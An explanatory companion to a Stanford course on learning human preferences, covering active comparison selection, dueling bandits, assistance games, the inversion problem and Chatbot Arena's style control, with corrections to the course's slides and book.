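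If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out all the weights that favour the other drive. The algorithm looks for the pair of drives whose less helpful answer would rule out the most weights. An ideal question halves the set of possible weights, so ten ideal questions would leave less than a thousandth of it. Because people do make mistakes, the algorithm makes weights that conflict with an answer less probable instead of deleting them. It keeps a sample of plausible weights and uses a gradient-based search to construct the next pair of drives.

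According to Stanford's elicitation slides, the car drives erratically before any questions, follows its lane after 30 and avoids collisions after 70. The slides also claim that active selection reaches a target faster, but they don't give the number of randomly chosen questions needed to reach the same stage, so students can't work out how many questions active selection saves.

If answers follow Bradley–Terry, this way of choosing questions can rate a useless question as one of the best available. Suppose the algorithm shows the same drive twice. Every set of weights then gives each answer a 50% chance, so the algorithm counts either answer as removing half the probability, and no question can guarantee removing more. Information gain gives this question a value of zero. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) makes a related criticism of earlier methods, which look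 for questions where the robot is uncertain of the answer without considering how easily a person can answer. Bıyık is a guest lecturer on the 2026 course and may discuss this there.

### Which mistakes matter more

Koyejo's lecture on metric elicitation, also called *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, opens with three classifiers and asks students which they would choose.

| Classifier | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
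|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.1% | 90% | 5% |
| Second | 89.6% | 50% | 1% |
| Third | 80.1% | 10% | 20% |

The point is that a cancer screen and a prediction of reoffending call for different choices, but the numbers can't all be right. The second classifier has lower false positive and false negative rates than the first, so it can't be less accurate on the same data. Its false negative rate was probably meant to be 10%. With that correction, all three rows fit a dataset in which 99% of cases are positive, and choosing between the classifiers involves a trade-off.

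The method, by Hiranandani, Koyejo and colleagues, assumes that a person values a classifier by a weighted sum of its true positives and true negatives. Plotting those two quantities for every possible classifier gives a convex region, with no dents, so the person's favourite lies on its edge. Along the relevant stretch of the edge, the value the person gives each classifier rises to a single peak and then falls. The person compares two neighbouring classifiers near the middle of the stretch, and the algorithm keeps the half on the side of the preferred one. Ten correct answers narrow the search to about a thousandth of the original stretch.

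The weights determine the decision rule. If a doctor gives true positives a weight of 0.9 and true negatives a weight of 0.1, the best classifier flags every patient with at least a 10% chance of having the disease.

Stanford's slides put the number of questions at the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, and call this exponentially better than the 1/ε² needed for general estimation. That comparison is unfair because the two figures assume different kinds of answers. Binary search keeps its advantage if people always answer correctly or make mistakes at a fixed rate below one half. Under Bradley–Terry, people make more mistakes as the two classifiers become more alike, so answers to the last few questions are almost random. Halving the error then takes about four times as many answers, as it does in ordinary estimation. The slides present the result as a theorem and include no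 experiments with doctors or other people.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for an exact information matrix. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats only the last layer as adjustable. Each pair of replies then has a list of feature differences (4,096 numbers in the paper's experiments), and the DPO loss gives an information matrix of the same form as before.

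Their algorithm, ADPO, starts with prompts that each have two replies and no label. In each round it estimates the current probabilities, finds the pair with the largest D-optimal gain, asks for a label and updates the matrix. To save time, it considers 256 random pairs per round and refits the model only when the number of labels has doubled. A second version, ADPO+, starts with labels for every pair and selects a useful subset to train on.

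The slides get this distinction wrong when they describe ADPO+ as choosing from "existing unlabeled pairs". ADPO+ uses all the labels before it selects anything, so it can reduce computing time but not the amount of annotation.

Kveton and colleagues first tested the algorithms on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. They turned it into 65,536 artificial comparisons, simulated the answers with a logistic model, and measured the largest error in the predicted log-odds of any comparison. Random selection reached its lowest error with 32,768 comparisons, and ADPO+ matched that with fewer than 8,192, less than a quarter as many. ADPO, the version that could save annotation, came second on this measure and was never worse than random selection, but the paper gives no similar ratio for it.

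They then trained two small language models on 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset in which an AI model ranked the replies. ADPO+ was best at giving preferred replies a clear margin, but no method was consistently best at predicting which reply the dataset preferred. The paper attributes this to many replies being of similar quality, so that small changes in the model could flip the predicted winner. That is plausible, but the test most useful to a developer still didn't show a clear benefit.

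The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest log-odds error shrinks at least as fast as d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. The error under random selection also shrinks as 1/√n when the data are varied enough, so this guarantee can't show that their method needs fewer labels. The slides state the bound for the parameters instead of the log-odds and call it the best possible rate, but the paper mentions that another style of proof would replace d with roughly √d.

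Later work has moved away from the simplified last layer. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to select data, and reports better results than existing methods across several models and preference datasets. The paper is probably worth adding when the slides are updated.

### Where the 80% comes from

On the first content slide of the elicitation deck, Stanford claims that well-chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost". The slide gives no source. The closest number elsewhere in the deck is "5–10x fewer demos", a saving of 80–90%, but it refers to robots that learn from demonstrations using pretrained visual representations. The closest experimental result is the CIFAR-10 saving of at least 75%, which came from the version that needs every label in advance.

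To get the same precision with 80% fewer comparisons, each chosen comparison has to carry five times as much information as a random one. With one unknown, a comparison can carry at most 0.25, so random comparisons would have to average at most 0.05, which is about what a comparison carries when it splits readers 95 to 5. This might happen in a dataset where a strong model wrote one reply in each pair and a weak model wrote the other. If the typical pair splits readers 73 to 27, choosing evenly split pairs can save only about 21% of the comparisons.

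Avoiding near-repeats can save more, especially in a large and repetitive pool. But selection can also make results worse, as it did on some tasks in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. So 80% is better understood as a possible result under favourable conditions, and a developer shouldn't budget for it without running a pilot study.

The slides also predict, again without a source, that active selection helps most with budgets below 10,000 comparisons. In the CIFAR tests, ADPO beat all the simpler methods on every measure at the larger sample sizes. This makes sense because early selections depend on poor estimates. When fewer comparisons are available, choosing them well matters more, but there is less data to guide the choice.

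### Close comparisons are hard to answer

The p(1 − p) formula scores close comparisons highest, and people find those hardest. A tired reader may give up on a close pair and click at random, which the formula doesn't account for.

If readers guess on 40% of the even comparisons and answer the rest carefully, the split stays 50/50, but the answers respond only 60% as strongly to the true difference. The information per comparison falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09, the same as for a 90/10 comparison answered carefully. An even comparison also loses its advantage if it takes nearly three times as long as a 90/10 one and the developer pays by the hour.

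Developers can make the questions easier without losing much information. A comparison that splits people 70/30 carries 0.21, or 84% of the maximum of 0.25 at an even split. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward that also cover a wide range of replies. Developers could first time a few hundred answers to see how much longer people spend on close pairs.

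Much of the evidence for active selection can't reveal this problem because nobody answers the questions live. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), for instance, uses GPT-4.1-mini in place of people in one experiment. Recorded human answers are better because they include real mistakes, but they don't show what happens when one person answers only close calls for an hour. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), who study how people rank robot behaviours, warn that focusing on efficient questions neglects what users expect from the process and can put them off using the robot at all.

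### When the model is wrong

An optimal design is optimal only for the model used to compute it. If a developer models warmth and brevity but readers also care about accuracy, the formula assigns no value to a pair that differs only in accuracy, so the developer will never ask about that pair. The answers to the other questions may not reveal the omission.

Similarly, asking the same reader the same question twice is a poor use of money under the model, but it is the most direct way to find out how consistent that reader is, which the model assumes.

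Disagreement between readers causes a different problem. If half of them always prefer reply A and half always prefer reply B, a model with one shared utility rates the replies as equally good, with less uncertainty as more comparisons are collected. The D-optimal gain from another comparison falls towards zero, so the developer stops asking, although every reader has a strong opinion.

The simplest protection is to draw some of the comparisons at random, perhaps a fifth, and keep them out of the selection process. The developer can then check predictions against a fair sample and see whether the selected comparisons helped. Stanford's elicitation deck has no slide on what to do if the model is wrong, though there would be time for one. The deck's lecture plan takes 100 minutes, and the book's suggested calendar allows a week and a half, or about 240 minutes at the length of CS329H's sessions.

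### Who gets asked

Developers also choose whom to ask. The Stanford book discusses this with its example of an AI assistant for peer reviewers at a machine learning conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. The assistant learns from past reviews, and its designers must decide whose reviews to study most closely. They could treat all reviewers equally, favour those who write long and punctual reviews, or use Fisher information to choose.

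In Stanford University's example, one reviewer is a senior professor with a light teaching load, whose reviews average 800 words. Another is a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks and writes 400-word reviews at midnight. The postdoc may be just as expert. If the designers treat length as a sign of thoroughness, the assistant learns the professor's style and becomes more useful to the professor. The professor then uses it more and supplies more data, while the postdoc gets poor suggestions and stops using it.

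The book attributes this outcome to active learning, but selecting by Fisher information does not mean favouring long reviews. The simulation that follows is titled "Stratified Sampling vs. Active Learning", but it compares uniform, length-based and stratified sampling, none of which uses Fisher information.

Fisher information can help a neglected group if the model has a separate utility for that group. Suppose senior reviewers have answered 20 even questions and junior reviewers four, with a prior variance of 1 for each group. Another senior answer would gain 0.041 and another junior answer 0.118, so the algorithm would select a junior reviewer next. The risk of neglect is greater with one shared utility, because the formula then gives both answers the same value and the dataset fills with answers from whoever is easiest to reach. The book also mentions the risk that a large group with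 complicated preferences may keep the model uncertain and so get most of the questions. That could happen if the model uses many more parameters for the large group.

The book's remedy is stratified sampling. Designers divide reviewers into groups, for example by seniority, type of institution and language, and collect a minimum number of answers from each. They can still use Fisher information to choose questions within a group. According to the book, stratified sampling takes more questions to reach the same overall quality.

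It is less clear about how many answers each group should provide, because it recommends a minimum for each group but also describes the groups as contributing "proportionally". These two rules can give very different numbers. With 1,000 questions, a group that makes up 2% of reviewers would get 20 under proportional sampling. Even if all 20 comparisons are close, the standard error is about 0.45 in log-odds, so a reply that the group prefers half the time could easily appear to have a win rate anywhere from 29% to 71%. A minimum of 100 questions narrows that range to 40–60%.

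Minimums use up more of the available questions as the number of groups grows. Splitting reviewers in two by seniority, by institution and by language gives eight groups, and asking each group 100 questions would take 800 of the 1,000. Designers therefore have to decide which differences are most likely to matter. They must also decide whether the extra answers from a small group should count fully in a shared model or only in proportion to the group's size, which is a question of aggregation.

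The 40% performance gap in this example is only an illustration, and the book and slides differ on how fast it appears. In the book's worked example, a 10% sampling bias produces the gap in one feedback cycle, while in Stanford's slides a 10% initial advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The book gives a formula in which the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' quality grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Starting from a 10% advantage, that formula gives 12% after one round, 41% after seven and more than a fourfold difference after 15.

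The formula assumes that doubling a group's data more than doubles the quality of its assistance, but returns usually diminish. If quality grew with the square root of the data, a 10% advantage would shrink to 5% after one round and about 2% after two. The gap might still widen if enough people quit, so a conference that ran such an assistant would need to track the quality of its suggestions and the number of people who quit, separately for each group.

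## Acting on preferences while still learning them

A research team can spend its whole budget on questions and use the answers later, but a film service has to recommend films to a new subscriber while still learning their taste. The subscriber's reaction to a film helps the service learn, but watching it also takes up their evening, so the most informative film may be the wrong one to recommend.

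If the service always shows its best guess, it may never discover a film the subscriber would like more, but if it experiments constantly, the subscriber sits through a lot of bad films. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. They judge an algorithm by its regret, the total utility lost compared with showing the best option every time. With a good algorithm, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

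### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for clinical trials. The algorithm keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the user's possible tastes given their responses so far. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw one set of tastes at random from the posterior.
2. Calculate every option's utility as if the draw were correct.
3. Show the option with the highest utility.
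4. Record the response and update the posterior.

In an example from Stanford University, a single number describes the user's taste, and an item's utility is that number times the item's feature. The three items have features of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3. After five responses, the posterior for the taste number is roughly a bell curve with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Draw | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Shown |
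|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.48 | Item 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.21 | Item 2 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.03 | Item 3 |

The book presents the last row as exploration but doesn't calculate how rare it is. Item 3 wins only if the draw is negative, or more than 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about 0.8% of rounds. Item 1 never wins, because item 2 is worth twice as much for any positive draw and item 3 is better for any negative one.

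The service would also learn faster by showing the favourite than by trying item 3. All three items provide information about the same number, but if the user accepts or rejects each item with logistic probability, a response to item 3 carries only about an eighth of the Fisher information of a response to item 2.

Exploration is more useful when each option has its own unknown utility. Suppose the estimate for film A is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate for film B is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A service that always shows the film with the higher estimate would never try B, but Thompson sampling would show B in about 31% of rounds. If later responses leave B's estimate at 0.5 but cut its standard deviation to 0.2, that share falls to about 1%.

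The method depends on a correct posterior. The book uses the Laplace approximation here too, and warns that an overconfident approximation makes the method stop exploring too early. In the three-item example, halving the standard deviation reduces the chance of trying item 3 from one in 120 to about one in 1.3 million.

Stanford University also describes online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the model's latest replies, as "essentially Thompson Sampling". That is misleading, because DPO trains one model and keeps no posterior. The model's replies vary, but how much they vary doesn't depend on uncertainty about people's preferences.

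### Duels

In a dueling bandit problem, the system repeatedly shows two options and learns only which one the user prefers. A search engine can do this by mixing the results of two rankings and recording which ranking's links people click.

Regret needs a new definition here because nobody observes a utility. Suppose the best option beats the second-best 60% of the time and the third-best 70% of the time, which are margins of 0.1 and 0.2 over 50%. If the system shows the second and third, strong regret for that round is 0.2 because it counts the worse option shown, and weak regret is 0.1 because it counts the better one. Weak regret makes sense if users can take the option they prefer. Strong regret reaches zero only when the system shows the best option against itself, and such a duel provides no information. The book also defines Bayesian regret, which averages an algorithm's regret over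 the problems it was expected to face.

Strong and weak regret both assume a best option exists. Suppose 40% of users rank three options in the order A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B in 80% of duels, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. Whichever option the system chooses, most users would prefer one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner to measure regret against.

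*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) solves this by letting the system choose at random. A von Neumann winner is a random mix of options that wins at least half its duels against every single option. Here the mix is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. Against A, it wins 50% of duels when it plays A, 20% when it plays B and 60% when it plays C. Weighted by how often it plays each option, these average exactly 50%. The same is true against B and C.

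Such a mix always exists. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly pick an option and a duel decides the winner. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random strategy that guarantees at least the value of the game, which is an even chance of winning because the rules are the same for both players.

The Stanford University chapter incorrectly describes a von Neumann winner as a mix of options that beats a uniformly random option more than half the time. Always showing A would meet this definition, with a 57% win rate, even though A loses to C. If the three groups of users were the same size, no mix would meet it, but a von Neumann winner would still exist. The chapter's summary correctly calls the winner a "minimax optimal mixed strategy".

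Near-copies of an option don't disturb the von Neumann winner the way they disturb the Borda score. If three extra copies of C were added to the list, B would go from the lowest average win rate to the highest, but the only change needed in the von Neumann winner's mix would be to split C's share among the copies.

A system that could tell the three groups apart would do better than randomising, because it would show all users their favourite. Contextual dueling bandits aim for this by learning a rule that chooses options using information about the user or the query. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey that the book recommends, describes one algorithm that runs two independent copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Dudík and colleagues note that the algorithm's time and memory requirements grow in proportion to the number of rules,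 so they also give faster methods for large sets of rules.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation extends duels to continuous ranges of options, such as the settings of an exoskeleton that helps someone walk. It fits a Gaussian process to the comparisons and uses it to pick the next pair. One method, qEUBO, picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. Another, qEI, picks the pair with the largest expected improvement on the current best, and can get stuck repeating the same comparison forever. The book advises using scores instead if people can give reliable ones.

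### When the person is teaching

All these methods treat the user as a source of data, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player in a game. In this game, now usually called an assistance game, the user and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the user knows. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible goals and updates it by watching the user act.

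In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip.

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
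|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Two staples would be the best choice for someone working alone, but the robot would take them to mean a strong preference for staples. By choosing differently, the person gives up 0.02 but gets 4.1 more from the robot.

The robot also has to interpret actions differently. If people only maximise the value of their own output, making one of each means θ is exactly 0.5, but if they are teaching, it means θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the machine should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals.

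A reward model doesn't account for people choosing a reply in order to teach the model what they want. Suppose a reader generally wants shorter replies and marks a short reply as better to convey that, although the longer one is more useful in this case. Standard RLHF would treat that mark as evidence that the short reply has higher utility. A machine playing an assistance game could account for the reader's motive, but only if it had a good model of how people teach.

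Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching by demonstration on a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot estimated the reward function more accurately and performed better when demonstrations were designed to teach than when they only maximised immediate reward. Their experiment had no human participants, and they concede that programming both players to follow the best joint plan is "clearly infeasible".

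### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house and starts building it. The assistant can't see the plan, but it can watch the person and place or break blocks itself. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. Laidlaw is a guest lecturer on Stanford's 2026 course.

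PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, barely worked. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant soon learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With one simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

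The team then used a more realistic simulated builder to compare it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's moves, and the fine-tuned one also learned to imitate a human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Builder's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 |
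| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they didn't test full RLHF because, they explain, people would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left is better than stepping up. That is reasonable, but the results therefore don't show that assistance games beat RLHF. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise at length with a simulated builder.

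The simulated builder was also fixed during training, so it never changed its behaviour to teach the assistant. The experiment tests how well a machine can infer a goal and help achieve it, but not the two-way adaptation in the paperclip example.

### Asking only when it helps

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. With its method, REVOIR, a model asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking.

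Suppose a chatbot assigns a 70% probability to the nervous presenter wanting sympathy. The right reply is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.2. Replying at once is then worth 0.7 on average, while asking first is worth 0.8. If the probability were 90%, replying at once would be worth 0.9, so the chatbot should reply without asking. Choosing questions by information gain, by contrast, can favour a question whose answer wouldn't change the reply.

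On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, the method often assigned no benefit to asking. However, another language model simulated the users, and real people may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

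### When tastes move

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the book's assumption that tastes are fixed. In the repeated games it studies, the person's goal may differ in every round, provided the sequence of goals is set in advance. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Ananthakrishnan is a guest lecturer on the course.

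The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant to see the reward after each round. The paper also proves fundamental limits when goals change in response to earlier rounds. This is a serious restriction for recommenders, since what people watch this month may change what they want next month.

People may also still be learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a machine that makes the final choice for a person. It observes which option the person asks for but not how much they enjoy the result. If the person already knows their tastes and makes only occasional mistakes, the machine can safely pick whatever they request most often. If they are still learning, the same rule can make a mistake permanent. Someone who has one bad meal at a good café may go back to their usual place, and an app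 that always orders from the place they choose most often will never give them a reason to reconsider.

A machine that accounts for the person's learning would send them to the café a few more times and then watch what they request. People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than better learners. Someone who repeats a choice after every good meal and switches after every bad one does poorly alone, because even the best café has bad days. But their next request reveals whether the last meal was good. Chan and colleagues prove that, when each result is either good or bad, a machine helping such a person can do as well as the best algorithm that sees the results directly.

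## When choices do not show what people want

Anyone who infers preferences from choices relies on an argument with three premises.

1. People have stable preferences.
2. They choose according to those preferences, apart from random noise.
3. The noise doesn't depend on the context in which they choose.

If all three assumptions hold, random errors cancel out as choices accumulate, leaving what people want. The Bradley–Terry model adds only the assumption that the noise follows a particular distribution.

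### Where each premise fails

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry records how quickly the bags run out and orders bigger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want. This is a problem for the first premise because what the owner wants in the shop differs from what they want in front of an open bag. Stanford University uses the same example and adds that habit can keep a behaviour going after the preference behind it has changed.

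The second premise fails when errors are biased in one direction. Suppose a reader who thought it over would value a short correct answer 1 unit more than a long one with a mistake, but at first glance length adds 1.5 units to the long answer's appeal. The reader then picks the long answer 62% of the time. Collecting ten thousand comparisons would only make a developer more certain, mistakenly, that the long answer is better.

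In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped when the judge was a language model, but made no significant difference with crowd workers. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve this problem, since Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

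Doctors' fatigue is a problem for the third premise. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. They know of no medical algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and say developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. The Stanford book makes a similar claim about prescribing but cites no study.

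Even purely random errors distort estimates of preference strength if their frequency varies. Suppose an annotator picks reply A over reply B 90% of the time in the morning. In the evening they compare C and D, and their preference for C is just as strong, but they click at random half the time, so they pick C only 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would estimate a reward gap of 2.2 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second.

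### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data don't directly measure. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need physics and the water's temperature and salinity to turn that time into a distance. Similarly, turning clicks into preferences requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks.

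Testing a model's predictions on new choices doesn't reveal where those choices differ from what people want. Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. An algorithm trained on their calls could predict new calls almost perfectly and still get the rule book's zone wrong. Anyone can check the rule book to find that error, but a reward model's developer has no equivalent record of what people want.

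Their best real example is an audit of Facebook that two of them co-wrote. In the United States, the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. This held even after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in the content. When asked, the users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers blame quick, automatic clicking, because they found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, and because time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. Survey answers can also mislead, since few people will admit to caring less about friends of another race, but that wouldn't explain why the feed and the friend suggestions differed.

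Whether a task is an inversion problem depends on its goal. A platform whose only goal is clicks has no inversion problem. For other goals, the definition raises the question of which mental state counts. Kleinberg et al. mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)".

The Stanford book's chapters use "inversion problem" in the same sense. In the book's notation, behaviour B depends on context C as well as mental state M, so P(B | M, C) differs from P(B | M). This difference does little harm if context varies at random, because its effects would average out over enough people. It causes trouble when context is correlated with the kind of person, as with the overworked postdoc whose reviews are short. The book's glossary, however, defines the inversion problem as the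 risk that a series of design choices that each look fair will produce an unfair result. That risk is real, but a student revising from the glossary would learn the wrong meaning of the term.

### Why more data can't settle it

Someone who eats Doritos every evening may love them and act on it. They may instead wish they ate fruit but lack self-control, or have no preference and eat whatever is nearest. They may even hate Doritos and reliably do the opposite of what they want. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits the behaviour as well as the others do.

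In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

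Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Many rewards fit the behaviour of a perfect expert, as Brunskill's quiz in the Stanford reinforcement learning course showed, but every reward fits once the expert may also make mistakes.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails too when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward R. Any sensible explanation (p, R) has a counterpart in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it gets. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives an observer almost no grounds for preferring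 R to its opposite.

Some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are probably simpler than the true one. The explanation that people want exactly what they do requires no description of human biases, while a realistic account requires a long one. This part of the argument is less formal because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

In theory, an assistant that knows nothing about the reward might lose at least half of the most it could possibly lose. But nobody starts out knowing nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond the behaviour itself. The result shows that preferences can't be learned from behaviour alone. It doesn't settle how much an observer must assume, which may be fairly little.

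### What a modest assumption can do

Temptation is a good test. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, uses an economic theory in which a person first chooses a menu, such as what to keep in the cupboard, and later chooses from it while tempted. In the theory's standard form, each food has a value u, which reflects what the person wants in advance, and a temptation v. At the cupboard they eat whatever has the highest u + v. Beforehand, they value a menu at

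highest u + v on the menu − highest v on the menu

Suppose fruit has u = 2 and v = 0, while crisps have u = 0 and v = 3. With both in the cupboard, the person eats crisps, because u + v is 3 for crisps and 2 for fruit. They value that cupboard at 3 − 3 = 0 and a cupboard with only fruit at 2, so they would rather not have crisps in the house. Someone who simply likes crisps, with u = 3 for crisps, u = 2 for fruit and no temptation, also eats crisps, but values the full cupboard at 3 and the fruit-only one at 2.

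Eating depends only on the sum u + v, so no record of what these two people eat can distinguish them, but one question about cupboards can. Milli proves that an algorithm can learn a person's preferences over menus of n items from a number of menu comparisons proportional to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer. With 20 foods there are over a million possible menus, but n² log n is only about 1,700 and n log n about 90, before constant factors.

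The method assumes that people foresee temptation. Someone who buys a family-sized bag, wrongly expecting it to last a week, would give misleading answers. The method also treats the earlier preference as the one that counts. Mindermann and Armstrong say that no data can supply this kind of assumption.

However, a more elaborate model of the person isn't always safer. Assistance games can model people's actions as attempts to teach the robot. Milli proves that in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, assuming the person is simply pursuing the reward is more robust. In experiments with human data, inference also suffered when the teaching assumption was wrong.

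Partial corrections can also work. Search engines once treated a click as a sign that a result was good, but people tend to click on whatever is near the top. Eye-tracking studies measured this position bias, and engineers used the findings to build better ranking algorithms without working out what searchers ultimately want.

### Style control

The first of CS329H's two Inversion lectures covers style control, a correction for annotators who are swayed by presentation. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry to the votes. In August 2024 its operators, LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), added four style terms to the model:

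probability that A wins = logistic function of (β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength. The z terms measure how far the two replies differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how much one of those differences sways voters. The regression estimates the β and γ values together, and the ranking uses only the β values.

For length, z is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that the features are comparable. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) therefore count as nearly equal, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

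Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models are equally strong and their replies match in formatting, a reply one unit longer on the rescaled measure wins about 56% of the time. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

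Although these effects look small, some ranks changed a lot. (Models can tie for a rank.)

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS's summary says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its table shows no overall change for that model with all four controls. A version of GPT-4o remained the top model on all prompts.

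The correction relies on the assumption that style and quality are separate. A reply that works through a problem step by step may be longer and more often right, and the regression could then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials. These could show how much length influences voters, but not whether it should, since some readers may want the detail.

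The site later extended the method to emoji and tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers who train on votes can thus learn voters' weaknesses along with their preferences. Even a small share of bad votes may matter, since researchers in *From Lists to Emojis* produced a significant formatting bias with less than 1% biased data.

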